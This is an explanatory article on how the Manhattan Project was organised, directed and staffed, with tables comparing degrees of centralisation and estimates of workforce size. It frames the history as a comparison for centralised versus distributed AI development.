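# The Manhattan Project as a comparison for centralised and distributed AI development

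## What was the Manhattan Project, and what does it mean to centralise an effort?

The Manhattan Project was the American-led programme, with British and Canadian partners, that built the first atomic bombs. It ran from 1942 to 1946 under the United States Army. In August 1945, about three years after the Army took charge, American aircraft dropped two of its bombs on Japanese cities. According to the historian of science Wellerstein in *The Manhattan Project*, no country has since produced a nuclear weapon faster.

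That speed has made the project a standard example of what a large organised effort can do. Goldberg (1995), in *Big Science*, treats it as the foremost symbol of Big Science, research that needs large teams, costly equipment and government money. Wellerstein notes that people have since called for "Manhattan Projects" for solar power, cybersecurity and cancer. People now call for one for artificial intelligence too. The question is whether the bomb project supports the lesson people draw from it, which is that one large directed effort is the best way to reach a hard technological goal, or even that somebody is bound to reach the goal that way. The first claim compares ways of organising work, while the second is a prediction about what governments and companies will do. Either could be true without the other, because governments and companies may not choose the arrangement that works best.

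Some people predict that a single large project will build the most advanced AI systems. Others argue that a crash programme, meaning one that accepts much higher cost to reach a goal sooner, would speed AI up, and people advise governments both for and against starting one. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that performs at least as well as people across nearly all intellectual tasks, although definitions vary. A frontier developer is a company or other body that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

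### From fission to the civilian commission

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that bombarding uranium with neutrons split its nuclei into two roughly equal pieces. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch calculated how much energy the splitting released, and Frisch named the process fission. Each fission also releases neutrons, usually two, which can split more nuclei. By early 1939 physicists understood that such a chain reaction might cause a very large explosion, or supply power if it could be controlled.

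In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that he had drafted with the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard. It warned that a uranium bomb was conceivable and that Germany might be working on one. Wellerstein dates the Manhattan Project proper from late 1942, when the United States moved from studying whether a bomb was feasible to building plants for it. Popular accounts often begin with the letter, but he objects that Einstein did not ask for a bomb. The early budgets support him. Roosevelt responded to the letter by appointing an Advisory Committee on Uranium, and the government's first outlay, in February 1940, was $6,000, according to Gosling (2010) in *The Manhattan Project*, an official history from the US Department of Energy.

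The choice of starting date affects the comparison with AI. From the earlier date, the bomb took six years, and university laboratories did most of the work in the first half. From the later date, it took about three years, nearly all under Army command, but much of the basic science had been done by then.

American research moved slowly until the summer of 1941. A British group, the MAUD Committee, then concluded that about ten kilograms of the right kind of uranium would make a bomb and that one could be ready in roughly two years. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's Office of Scientific Research and Development, took the British findings to Roosevelt that October, two months before the United States entered the war. Bush's office could fund research but had little capacity for large construction, so during 1942 he handed the building of plants to the Army Corps of Engineers. On 13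 August the Army established the Manhattan Engineer District, which ran the project and gave it its name. Its first offices were in Manhattan. Leslie Groves, the engineer officer who had overseen the construction of the Pentagon, took command of the whole effort in September, and on 28 December Roosevelt approved full-scale production plants.

The first test explosion, code-named Trinity, took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, with the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT. American bombers dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Manhattan Project* (2017) gives estimates of between 90,000 and 166,000 deaths at Hiroshima in the first four months, and perhaps 80,000 at Nagasaki by the end of the year. Japan surrendered on 14 August. The Manhattan Engineer District carried on for more than a year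 while Congress argued over who should control the new industry. In January 1947 a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over its operations.

### Two explosives and two bomb designs

Most of what the project built was for obtaining enough nuclear material for a handful of bombs. Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are atoms of one element with different numbers of neutrons. Less than 1 per cent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which inhibits one. The two isotopes behave identically in chemical reactions, so a separation plant has to use their tiny difference in weight, which is three neutrons per atom.

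In 1940 physicists could already separate the lighter atoms of uranium from the heavier ones on a laboratory bench. They sent a beam of uranium through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter atoms more, and caught the two streams in different receivers. According to Gosling, however, a single instrument would have needed 27,000 years to separate one gram. Producing enough for a bomb would require an enormous number of machines working at once. The designers of the electromagnetic plant estimated that 2,000 beam sources and collectors would produce 100 grams a day. At that rate, the MAUD Committee's ten kilograms would take a hundred days. In July 1943 the bomb designers warned that they would need three times as much material as earlier estimates had indicated.

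Other ways of separating the isotopes also had to be done on a large scale. In gaseous diffusion, pumps force a uranium gas through a barrier full of microscopic holes. The lighter molecules get through slightly faster, and engineers repeat the step in a long cascade of stages until the small gains add up. In thermal diffusion, the lighter isotope gathers near the hot wall of a tall column and drifts to the top. No single method produced enough in time, so the project ended up running them in series. According to Wellerstein, the thermal plant raised the share of uranium-235 from 0.72 to 0.86 per cent, the gaseous diffusion plant raised it to 23 per cent, and the electromagnetic plant brought it to an average of 84 per cent.

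Plutonium offered a way around isotope separation. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, it becomes uranium-239, which decays within days into plutonium-239. This isotope of an artificial element fissions even more readily than uranium-235. A nuclear reactor supplies the neutrons. It runs on natural uranium, with a moderator such as graphite to slow the neutrons and keep the reaction going at a controllable rate. Because plutonium is a different element from uranium, chemists can dissolve the used fuel and extract the plutonium.

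The plutonium route needed its own factories. The first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942, ran at half a watt. The design for a production reactor called for 200 tons of uranium, 1,200 tons of graphite and 75,000 gallons of cooling water a minute. Each ton of fuel yielded about 225 grams of plutonium, and the fuel was so radioactive that operators had to handle it by remote control from behind thick concrete. By Gosling's estimate, the chemical plant scaled up the laboratory procedure a billion-fold.

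A bomb also has to bring together a critical mass of the material, the quantity that sustains an uncontrolled chain reaction, before stray neutrons set off a weak reaction that blows the pieces apart. The simpler design, the gun, uses ordinary explosive to fire one piece of material down a barrel into another. The designers at first meant to use it for both uranium and plutonium. In the summer of 1944 they found that plutonium from reactors contained a second isotope, plutonium-240, which emits neutrons spontaneously and would start the reaction before the two pieces had fully come together.

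The remaining option was implosion. Shaped charges around a ball of plutonium detonate at the same instant and squeeze the metal to more than twice its normal density, at which point it becomes critical. Hardly anyone had tried explosives work this precise. The bomb laboratory reorganised around the problem in August 1944. The staff lists in the Physics History Network's *The Manhattan Project and predecessor organizations* show a new division for explosives and another for weapon physics, each with groups for particular parts of the implosion problem. The Trinity and Nagasaki bombs were plutonium implosion devices. The Hiroshima bomb was a uranium gun, which was used without a full test because its designers trusted it and had no enriched uranium to spare.

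### The sites

Uranium separation took place at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which had the electricity for it. The site held the electromagnetic plant (Y-12), the gaseous diffusion plant (K-25), the thermal diffusion plant (S-50) and a pilot reactor (X-10) that produced the first useful samples of plutonium. Full-scale plutonium production took place at Hanford, in Washington State, where three large reactors drew cooling water from the Columbia River and the chemical plants were miles from the reactors in case of accident. J. Robert Oppenheimer's staff designed the bombs at the Los Alamos laboratory, on an isolated mesa in New Mexico.

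University laboratories had developed the processes used at these three sites. The University of Chicago worked on reactors and plutonium chemistry, the University of California at Berkeley on electromagnetic separation, and Columbia University on gaseous diffusion. Smaller sites had narrow tasks. In Dayton, Ohio, the Monsanto Chemical Company purified polonium for the device that starts the chain reaction, some of it in a former playhouse, without the neighbours' knowledge. The Canadian part of the effort included a laboratory in Montreal and a heavy-water reactor at Chalk River, Ontario. Bomber crews trained at Wendover airfield in Utah, and a team assembled the combat bombs on the Pacific island of Tinian. Wellerstein counts several hundred locations in all, including more than two dozen universities.

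### What "centralised" can mean

In a centralised effort, a single authority allocates money, people and tasks towards one goal. In a distributed effort, several independent groups choose their own methods, and they compete or share results. The Manhattan Project seems centralised by this definition, though its sites were spread across the United States. "Centralised" covers at least seven questions: who decides, who pays, who does the work, where they do it, who knows what, how many technical routes they try, and how many rival projects exist. Somebody who calls for a new Manhattan Project may want more public money, one director, one guarded campus or an end to competition, and evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

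The American uranium work of 1940 is a useful baseline because it had the same goal and involved many of the same people. The table compares it with the project as it stood in 1944.

| Question | American uranium research, 1940 | Manhattan Project, 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Distributed: individual laboratories, with a government committee advising on grants | Centralised: one general, answering to a small committee |
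| Who pays? | Mostly distributed: private foundations, with some federal money | Centralised: the federal government |
| Who does the work? | Distributed: university scientists | Distributed: companies, universities and the Army |
| Where? | Distributed: several campuses and institutes | Mixed: hundreds of sites, but bomb design at one |
| Who knows what? | Mixed: open publication at first, then a ban on it | Centralised: a few leaders see the whole, most workers only their own task |
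| How many technical routes? | Several: four ways to separate uranium, and work on a reactor | Several: three ways to enrich uranium, plutonium as an alternative, and two bomb designs |
| How many rival projects? | Several: early work in Britain, France and Germany | Few: small efforts in Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union; Britain has joined the Americans |

Decisions and money moved to the centre between 1940 and 1944, but the number of technical routes hardly changed, because the central leadership chose to pursue several. In May 1942 the scientists who led the government's uranium programme compared four ways of producing bomb material: gaseous diffusion, the centrifuge, electromagnetic separation and the plutonium reactor. They could not tell which would succeed, so they recommended pursuing all four at once, a strategy known as parallel approaches. A market of competing laboratories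 produces such variety without anyone planning it, whereas here a single authority planned and funded the routes and could cancel them, as it did with the centrifuge in November 1942 after its parts kept failing from vibration.

The project's handling of information is harder to classify than the table suggests. Groves relied on compartmentalisation, giving each worker only the information needed for their own task. Operators at Y-12 watched dials and turned knobs without knowing that they were steering beams of uranium. At the outlying sites, Wellerstein says in Live Science's *What was the Manhattan Project?*, "you're making plutonium; you don't know why you're making plutonium." At Los Alamos, however, Groves accepted Oppenheimer's proposal for a secret, remote laboratory where scientists could exchange ideas freely. The project therefore kept its work secret from the world and from most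 of its own workforce, while the people who designed the weapon discussed it fairly openly among themselves.

The number of rivals a project has depends on where one draws the boundary. Inside the United States, the Navy supported separate research on thermal diffusion, which Groves had lost track of until Oppenheimer wrote to him in April 1944. Abroad, Britain had given up on a full programme of its own and sent scientists to work under American leadership. The rival that mattered most to the participants was Germany, where Army Ordnance had reviewed the prospects in early 1942 and decided against a major weapons programme. The Americans did not know this, so they believed they were in a race and organised themselves accordingly. Gosling records that Allied fears of a German bomb lasted until an intelligence mission in 1944. The seventh question therefore needs separate answers for a project's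 actual rivals and the rivals its leaders believe it has.

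## How was the Manhattan Project directed, and who did the work?

Groves commanded the whole Manhattan Project but made only some of its decisions. Private companies and universities did most of the work. The plutonium plant at Hanford involved every level of the organisation, from the President down to the engineers and physicists.

### From the President to the plants

Roosevelt made the largest decisions. In December 1942 he approved full-scale plants for plutonium and uranium in response to a report from Bush, who itemised $500 million of spending and expected no bomb before 1945. By then Roosevelt had little left to decide. The Department of Energy's *Final Approval to Build the Bomb* describes a series of smaller commitments that led to the approval, including a tentative go-ahead in January 1942. Roosevelt also kept foreign relations for himself, leaving Bush only technical liaison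 with other countries, according to Smyth's official 1945 report, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*.

The Military Policy Committee supervised the project for him. Bush chaired it, with the chemist James Conant as his deputy, and a general and an admiral represented the Army and the Navy. The committee decided which production methods to fund and how much risk to take. Gosling records that in November 1942 it chose to go straight from research to industrial plants, without the small pilot plants that chemical engineers normally build first. The committee also dealt with policy. According to Arjun Makhijani, who has written about the choice of targets, its members discussed staffing, radioactive poisons, a cover story for Los Alamos and where to use the first bomb at a meeting in May 1943.

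Groves had executive responsibility under this committee. He could choose sites, appoint contractors and settle disputes between laboratories, and he often acted before anyone above him had formally approved. Within two days of his appointment he moved to acquire the Oak Ridge site. On 1 December 1942 he told DuPont, the chemical company, to start designing and building plutonium reactors. Fermi's team ran the first reactor a day later, and Roosevelt gave his approval four weeks after that. In January 1943 Groves accepted the Hanford site.

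The Manhattan Engineer District carried out such decisions through contracts, purchases and inspections. Colonel Kenneth Nichols ran it from Oak Ridge from the summer of 1943, while Groves kept a small headquarters in Washington. An Army engineer with his own office supervised each large site. At Hanford, DuPont's staff produced the detailed design, hired the builders and later operated the reactors. Physicists at the University of Chicago supplied the basic reactor design and checked DuPont's drawings. The company and the university had wide freedom over how to make plutonium, but could not decide how much the country needed.

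Los Alamos was run differently, as Groves and Conant (1943) explained to Oppenheimer in the *Groves-Conant Letter*. As scientific director, Oppenheimer ran the research and was responsible for secrecy among the civilians. A separate Army commander was in charge of the soldiers, housing and fences, and reported to Groves rather than to Oppenheimer. Groves and Conant also planned to make the scientists Army officers once dangerous large-scale experiments began, in 1944 at the earliest. Several physicists Oppenheimer wanted to recruit objected, and the laboratory remained civilian.

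### Companies and contracts

The first plan gave one engineering firm, Stone and Webster, responsibility for nearly everything. Groves concluded that the job was too big for it and divided the work. The main contractors had these tasks:

| Contractor | Main task |
|---|---|
| DuPont | Designed, built and ran the Hanford plutonium plant; built the pilot reactor at Oak Ridge |
| Stone and Webster | Designed and built the electromagnetic plant, Y-12, and much of the town of Oak Ridge |
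| Tennessee Eastman, part of the Kodak company | Ran Y-12 |
| Kellex, which the engineering firm M. W. Kellogg set up for the purpose | Designed the gaseous diffusion plant, K-25 |
| Union Carbide | Ran K-25 |
| H. K. Ferguson | Built the thermal diffusion plant, S-50 |
| University of California | Ran Los Alamos, as well as the Berkeley laboratory that developed electromagnetic separation |

Companies could not quote a price, as they normally would, for factories that had no settled design. Under most of the large contracts, the government therefore repaid a company's costs and added a fixed fee agreed in advance, which left the government with almost all the financial risk. The fixed fee did not reward waste, as a percentage of costs would have, but it gave companies little reason to economise.

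DuPont accepted the least generous terms. After the First World War, critics had accused it of profiteering from explosives, and its directors did not want to face the charge again. The company took a fee of one dollar, gave up patent rights and insisted on leaving the atomic business after the war. The University of California worked without profit under the kind of contract Bush's research office already used with universities.

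### The AAA rating

During the war, the War Production Board, which controlled American industry, required manufacturers to fill military orders by priority rating, highest first. A customer with a high rating could therefore get materials before others without paying more. The highest rating was AAA, followed by AA-1, AA-2 and AA-3.

The Manhattan District's official history of its purchasing (1947) records that the project's standard priority rating remained AA-3, level with other war construction, because a higher one would have attracted attention. It rose to AA-2X in March 1943 and to AA-1 only in July 1944. From 26 September 1942, however, the district could use an AAA rating for particular orders that would otherwise arrive too late. *Groves takes command*, an anniversary article about Los Alamos, implies that Groves won broader priority than this, by a bluff. In its account, the head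 of the board refused him, Groves threatened to tell the President that the project would have to close for lack of the board's support, and the official gave way.

That power let Groves's officers clear a bottleneck without giving all of the project's orders priority over the rest of the war effort. From June 1943 the district could also buy machine tools without the board's prior approval, and the board issued hundreds of special directives to move the project's orders forward. When a material was too scarce even with these privileges, engineers found a substitute. At Y-12 they wound the magnets with silver from the Treasury because other war work needed the copper.

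The Manhattan District's historians believed that the project could not have succeeded without its priority. They were describing their own organisation's work, but the claim is plausible, since every plant depended on pumps, pipes and electrical equipment that other war programmes also wanted. Congress and the President had already placed private factories across the country under wartime control, so the priority system let Groves draw on their output in a way that his budget alone could not.

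### Several routes at once

On 5 October 1942 Groves asked the scientists at Chicago how accurately they could estimate the amount of material needed for one bomb. He expected an error of 25 or 50 per cent. They told him their estimate was right to within a factor of ten, so 100 pounds could mean anything from 10 to 1,000. In his memoirs, he compared himself to a caterer who must prepare for between ten and a thousand guests.

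Similar uncertainty led the scientists to recommend in May 1942 that the project pursue every production method at once. The management researcher Sylvain Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, quotes the argument Conant made to Bush that month. Five methods seemed equally promising: three ways of separating uranium, and reactors with either graphite or heavy water as the moderator. Conant worried that unforeseen delays might put one method six months or a year behind another. Discarding two or three early might therefore mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously" and losing time, even if every method eventually worked.

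In November, Groves appointed a committee to make one more check before the money was committed. Its members were Warren Lewis, a chemical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and three men from DuPont. They spent two weeks visiting the laboratories in New York, Chicago and Berkeley. They ranked gaseous diffusion first and recommended only a small electromagnetic plant, because they doubted that Ernest Lawrence, who led the work at Berkeley, could make enough uranium-235 to matter militarily.

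Conant disagreed because a gaseous diffusion plant would deliver no enriched uranium until the whole plant was running, whereas electromagnetic machines might produce enough for a bomb in 1944 if all went well. On 10 December he and the committee compromised on a medium-sized electromagnetic plant. Roosevelt then approved that plant, full-scale gaseous diffusion and plutonium plants, and heavy water facilities. Groves also overruled the committee's advice to test reactors at pilot scale first. DuPont did build a pilot reactor at Oak Ridge, but designed Hanford without waiting for the results.

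By the spring of 1944, neither uranium plant was enriching uranium as planned. K-25 was not yet in production, and Y-12 had repeatedly missed its targets. The remedy came from the physicist Philip Abelson's separate research for the Navy on thermal diffusion, a method the project's leaders had judged unpromising at the outset. Oppenheimer suggested that Groves use it to enrich uranium slightly and let the other plants do the rest, instead of treating it as a complete process.

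The thermal plant enriched uranium only slightly, from 0.72 to 0.86 per cent uranium-235, but this was still useful. If Y-12 could process only a fixed quantity of uranium each day, feeding it this material would give it nearly a fifth more uranium-235 to collect.

Groves sent a committee to inspect Abelson's work and then gave H. K. Ferguson 90 days to build 21 copies of the Navy's experimental plant. He put the new plant, S-50, beside K-25's power station, which could supply the steam it needed. At first the operators fed the output of S-50 and K-25 separately into Y-12. In February 1945 the production committee at Oak Ridge worked out that uranium should go through S-50, then K-25, then Y-12, and K-25's performance in April confirmed this order.

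Lenfle points out that this was possible because all three plants produced the same substance at different concentrations, so one plant's output could become another's input without anyone redesigning the machinery. The uranium and plutonium routes could not be combined in this way. The episode is also evidence against giving one authority sole control over research. Groves could build S-50 within months because he controlled money and contractors, but he had a design to copy only because the Navy had kept working on a method that his own project had dropped.

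### The plutonium gun fails

At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer ranked the gun design first among the possible bombs. Most of the effort went into a plutonium gun, since it would be fairly easy to adapt for uranium. A small group worked on implosion as a back-up. A still smaller group studied the "Super", a bomb that would use fission to set off nuclear fusion, although nobody expected it to be ready during the war.

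The physicists had known from the start that frequent spontaneous fission would ruin the plutonium gun, but they had only microscopic samples made in a cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles. In April 1944 they received the first plutonium from the pilot reactor at Oak Ridge. Its rate of spontaneous fission was five times higher than that of the cyclotron samples. Plutonium is exposed to neutrons for much longer in a reactor, and some of it absorbs a neutron and becomes plutonium-240, the isotope that caused the higher rate. The physicists repeated the measurements until July and got the same result.

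Removing the plutonium-240 was impractical. It differs from plutonium-239 by one neutron, whereas the uranium isotopes differ by three, so the project would have needed another plant even more difficult than those at Oak Ridge. Hanford was about to start producing plutonium, but Los Alamos had no workable bomb that could use it. The laboratory had a workable design for a uranium bomb, but Oak Ridge had not enriched enough uranium.

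Oppenheimer redirected the laboratory to implosion within about two weeks. He could do so because the back-up group had been working on it for more than a year and the mathematician John von Neumann had shown in autumn 1943 how the idea might be made practical. The uranium gun was well advanced and needed few people. Oppenheimer still allowed for the possibility that the new measurements were wrong. In a letter of 18 July, he told Groves that the staff should wind down the plutonium gun so that they could resume it within the next month without losing more than a month's work.

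Implosion was mainly a problem of how metals flow under enormous pressure, which few nuclear physicists understood. Separate groups worked simultaneously on the explosive charges, the detonators and the source of the first neutrons, often trying several methods on the same question. Gillier and Lenfle, in *Experimenting in the Unknown*, find that the experimenters lacked an adequate theory, suitable instruments and an organisation for the work, so they had to develop all three as they went.

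Oppenheimer also changed the laboratory's management as the design matured. He first set up committees to coordinate the implosion groups. After the design was frozen around the end of February 1945, a new one, which the staff called the "cowpuncher committee", drove the work to completion. Groves had resisted a full test because of its cost, but he agreed that too much doubt remained to skip it.

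### Spare channels at Hanford

DuPont protected the plutonium plant differently, by giving its reactors room for more fuel than the physicists had planned. Its engineers were designing the reactors while physicists were still studying the reactions inside them, and the company expected surprises. The Chicago design had about 1,500 channels for uranium fuel, arranged roughly in a circle through a block of graphite. DuPont's engineers, led here by George Graves, added channels in the corners of the block, for a total of 2,004. Some of the Chicago physicists thought the extra channels were a waste of time and money.

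The first Hanford reactor started up in late September 1944. After some hours at higher power, the chain reaction began to fade, even though the operators withdrew the control rods to keep it going. It stopped, recovered the next day and then faded again.

John Wheeler, a physicist working with DuPont, had earlier considered whether the products of fission might impede a reactor's chain reaction, and he soon identified the cause. Fission produces iodine-135, half of which decays into xenon-135 in under seven hours. Xenon-135 is an extraordinarily strong absorber of the neutrons that would otherwise split more uranium. Half of the xenon decays in about nine hours, which explained why the reactor could run again after sitting idle. Earlier reactors had run at such low power that nobody had noticed the effect.

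More fuel would produce enough extra neutrons to make up for the loss. The operators loaded the spare channels, and the reactor reached full power in February 1945. Without those channels, DuPont would have had to run the reactors well below their planned output or rebuild them, because nobody could drill new holes through a highly radioactive core.

DuPont's engineers added the extra channels without an order from Groves or a request from the physicists who understood reactors best. The engineers were used to building chemical plants whose behaviour they could not fully predict, and they had enough independence to insist on a margin. Spare capacity guards against a different danger from the one that parallel approaches address. Planners can choose parallel approaches when they know several ways to reach a goal, but DuPont had only one reactor design for Hanford and did not know what would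 go wrong with it.

### Was the project well planned?

Lenfle's 2011 study builds on his longer 2008 working paper, *Proceeding in the Dark*, whose title comes from Groves's description of the project's position in October 1942. Lenfle divides the project into three periods. Until mid-1944, its leaders treated the alternative methods as competitors and waited to see which would win. In the crisis of that summer, they began to combine methods, add a new one and move people between them. From February 1945, they fixed the designs and prepared the bombs for use.

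The project had long been a textbook example of parallel research. In 1959 Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, used it to argue that trying several designs can be economical when time is short and early estimates are unreliable. RAND's economists also found that the benefit of each additional attempt falls quickly after the third or fourth. For example, if each method has an independent, even chance of working, two methods give a 75 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, four give about 94 per cent, and a fifth adds only about 3 percentage points.

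In Lenfle's view, this way of thinking leaves out Groves and Oppenheimer's most useful choices. Economists had imagined a manager who eventually picks the best option from a fixed list. At Oak Ridge, the managers revived a discarded option and then combined three methods. The simple calculation cannot represent that, because it treats each method as succeeding or failing on its own.

Modern project managers usually define the goal, divide the work into phases and approve each phase before starting the next. In *Lost Roots* (2010), Lenfle and Loch argue that the Manhattan Project succeeded by doing almost the opposite, through parallel trials and repeated trial and error. They write that it "did not even remotely correspond" to what the profession now regards as standard practice (quoted in Acquisition Talk, *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management*,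 2020). They trace the change to the 1960s, when the US Department of Defense began to value control over flexibility.

The three episodes support much of this argument. Groves began building plants before the research was complete, and no early plan included the path that uranium finally took through Oak Ridge. The project kept changing its plans, but detailed planning still mattered within each route. DuPont could not have built Hanford by improvising, and Groves needed contracts, schedules and priority ratings to obtain equipment on time.

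One successful case also cannot show that parallel trials caused the success, since a wasteful project might use them and fail. Lenfle recognises that conditions were unusual, including the project's nearly unlimited resources. He considers a powerful central management essential, because somebody had to see all the options to combine them or move people between them. Lenfle and Loch (2017), in *Has Megaproject management lost its way?*, add that wartime managers faced fewer competing interests than managers of large projects do today, so some of the old methods may no longer work.

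### Compartmentalisation

Managers compartmentalised the work by dividing tasks so that few workers could infer the project's purpose, giving materials and sites code names, and restricting visits and correspondence between laboratories. Scientists at Chicago could not freely discuss their work with those at Los Alamos, even when they were old colleagues.

Security was Groves's main reason for these rules, but he also believed that scientists who knew about other parts of the project would spend time on them instead of their own work. According to *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg, 1995), he regarded the scientists' contribution as crucial, but as only one of many that the project needed. From his position, there was no need for a pump manufacturer to understand nuclear physics or for a physicist to know when the pumps would arrive.

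Bomb design was harder to divide in this way. A change in the purity of the plutonium could rule out the gun design, and a change in the explosives could affect the theorists' calculations. Los Alamos was therefore exempt from much of the system, and it held a weekly colloquium where staff discussed the laboratory's problems. Groves tolerated the colloquium mainly because he thought it was good for morale. The exemption covered the scientific staff inside the fence, but not everyone who worked there.

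Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos as a young theoretical physicist, described one group of workers in his 1975 lecture *Los Alamos from Below*. The Army had selected technically gifted young soldiers to operate punched-card calculating machines for the implosion work. Nobody told them what the numbers meant, and they worked slowly. Oppenheimer then got permission for Feynman to explain the purpose. According to Feynman, the soldiers became enthusiastic, worked at night and invented better procedures, and they solved nine problems in three months after solving only three in the previous nine.

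Those figures imply a ninefold increase in speed, but explaining the work to the soldiers cannot account for all of it. Feynman was recalling events from thirty years earlier. He had also taken charge of the group, and its members had learned to run several problems through the machines together by using cards of different colours. Still, the soldiers devised some of those improvements themselves, which they could hardly have done without knowing what they were calculating.

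In the same lecture, Feynman described a more dangerous effect of the secrecy. Workers at Oak Ridge were storing enriched uranium without knowing that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction. Army officers had withheld the explanation to protect the secret of the bomb. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to Oak Ridge to say that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for safety at the plant unless the staff there understood the danger. The officers relented, and the engineers redesigned the storage and handling of the uranium.

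These exceptions suggest that Groves adjusted the rules when ignorance threatened the work. Rohin Borpujari's *Open Secrecy and Social Capital in Technological Innovation* (2021) describes the underlying trade-off between letting more people in, which brings more useful exchange, and keeping them out, which protects the knowledge. His later research, summarised by the Swedish institute Esbri, treats secrecy as something managers have to adapt as a project develops.

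### How centralised was it?

Groves and his superiors firmly controlled the goal, the money and the supply of materials, but they controlled methods much more loosely. On most of the seven questions about centralisation, the project combined a strong centre with considerable freedom elsewhere.

| Question | What the centre controlled | What others controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The goal, the size of the plants and the choice of contractors | Engineering methods, and the direction of research within each laboratory |
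| Who pays? | The federal government, which also bears the financial risk | Very little: companies risk their staff and reputations more than their money |
| Who does the work? | Army officers supervise, inspect and guard | Companies and universities design, build and operate |
| Where? | Groves approves the three main sites | University scientists and equipment suppliers mostly stay where they are |
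| Who knows what? | A few leaders see the whole project | Scientists share ideas within Los Alamos; most workers know only their own task |
| How many technical routes? | The Military Policy Committee funds several and drops the centrifuge | Scientists propose the routes and develop back-ups |
| How many rival projects? | One main American project, with British participation | The Navy develops thermal diffusion separately until Groves adopts it in 1944 |

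## How many people and how much money did it take?

The Manhattan Project employed 125,310 people at its peak in June 1944, but its contractors hired about 610,000 between 1942 and the end of 1946, including people who stayed only briefly. Writers quote both figures, rounded to 125,000 and 600,000, as the number of people who worked on the bomb. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, takes both from a once-secret personnel volume of the official Manhattan District History. He read the higher figure off a bar chart.

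The figures are so far apart because people left constantly. By the end of 1946 more than 560,000 had resigned, lost their jobs or finished their part of the construction, and 41,060 remained.

### Estimating the wartime total

A count of the people who made the wartime bombs should leave out anyone who joined after August 1945. Wellerstein had no exact figures for how many joined before then, so he assumed that contractors replaced a fixed share of their workers every month. He chose 17 per cent because that rate came closest to reproducing the known total of 610,000 hires. At that rate, contractors would have had to hire about 21,000 people a month at the June 1944 peak to keep the workforce the same size.

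The same rate gives a rough count of post-war hires. The monthly workforce figures from September 1945 to December 1946 add up to about 759,000, and 17 per cent of that is about 129,000 hires. Subtracting these from 610,000 leaves about 481,000. Wellerstein gets about 485,000, which he rounds to half a million.

Using one rate throughout is the weak point. After the war the workforce was shrinking, so contractors did not need to replace everyone who left. Most of the remaining workers were plant operators, who had changed jobs much less often than builders. At the operators' wartime rate of 6.6 per cent, there would have been only about 50,000 post-war hires, and the wartime total would be nearer 560,000.

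A count of hires can also include the same person twice. The Manhattan District recorded that many builders took jobs in the plants once construction ended, and that its staff steered workers leaving one contractor to jobs with another. If contractors recorded these moves as new hires, there were fewer people than hires, but nobody can tell how many fewer.

On the other hand, the figures cover only contractors' employees. They leave out the soldiers, who by the time of the bombing of Hiroshima included more than 3,600 men the Army had picked for their scientific or technical skills. They also appear to leave out workers at firms that simply sold the project equipment at an agreed price.

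### Builders, operators and scientists

Two-thirds of the people at work in June 1944 were building the plants. The Manhattan District's monthly figures show how the workforce changed as the plants began to operate:

| Month | Construction | Operation and research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1944 | 87,732 | 33,907 | 121,639 |
| June 1944 | 84,547 | 40,763 | 125,310 |
| November 1944 | 51,937 | 59,289 | 111,226 |
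| May 1945 | 34,815 | 68,928 | 103,743 |
| December 1945 | 8,153 | 46,564 | 54,717 |
| December 1946 | 3,003 | 38,057 | 41,060 |

Nearly all of these people worked at or for the two production sites. Construction at Oak Ridge employed 46,600 people at its height in April 1944, and construction at Hanford employed about 44,000 that June. Tennessee Eastman had 22,500 employees at Y-12 in August 1945.

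Los Alamos barely shows on the District's employment chart. Wellerstein puts the number of people there at "a couple thousand people at most", less than a tenth of Tennessee Eastman's workforce at one plant. His figure excludes the soldiers stationed at Los Alamos. The Army later allotted its Los Alamos detachment 3,956 places. Even if soldiers had filled all of them during the war, the laboratory would have had only about a twentieth as many people as the whole project at its peak.

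The District's tables combine researchers and plant operators in one column, so the number of scientists has to be estimated. A few thousand is a reasonable estimate, given the size of Los Alamos, the university laboratories and the Army's technical recruits. The Navy also lent up to 145 officers trained in engineering, chemistry or physics, most of them to fill gaps until civilians could take over.

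### Who the workers were

The Manhattan District wrote that it needed everyone from common labourers to Nobel Prize winners. Scientists came through contracts with universities, and managers often came from other branches of the contractors' businesses. Building unions supplied most of the skilled craftsmen. The labourers' union had too few members to meet the demand, so paid recruiters toured government employment offices to find unskilled workers. Recruiters for Oak Ridge began with six states in the south-east, one of the few regions that still had spare labour.

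The project had priority for people as well as materials. From 1943, government employment offices in some regions sent suitable applicants to the project before telling them about any other job, and in June 1944 the project received the highest national priority for labour. The War Manpower Commission, which controlled wartime employment, could also release scarce workers to the project over their employers' objections. When Oak Ridge and Hanford needed 2,500 more electricians, Groves, the War Department and the electricians' union arranged to borrow them from other employers for 90 days at a time.

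Many of the operators at Y-12 were young women, later called "calutron girls" after the separation machines. One of them, Dorothy Wilkinson, took the job straight from high school because her brother had died at Pearl Harbor. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?* quotes her among many workers who joined out of patriotism, for the wages or from scientific curiosity. It gives no count of the women, but Tennessee Eastman's records break down the reasons for leaving for men, for women and for both together. Comparing these percentages implies that women made up about two-fifths of those who resigned in early 1945.

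Black workers also came for the wages, and they faced segregation at both Oak Ridge and Hanford. Kattie Strickland worked as a cleaner at Oak Ridge, where her husband also had a job. The rules barred the couple from living together, although the white women she worked with could live with their husbands. She paid $1.50 a week for a bed and still earned more money than she had ever seen.

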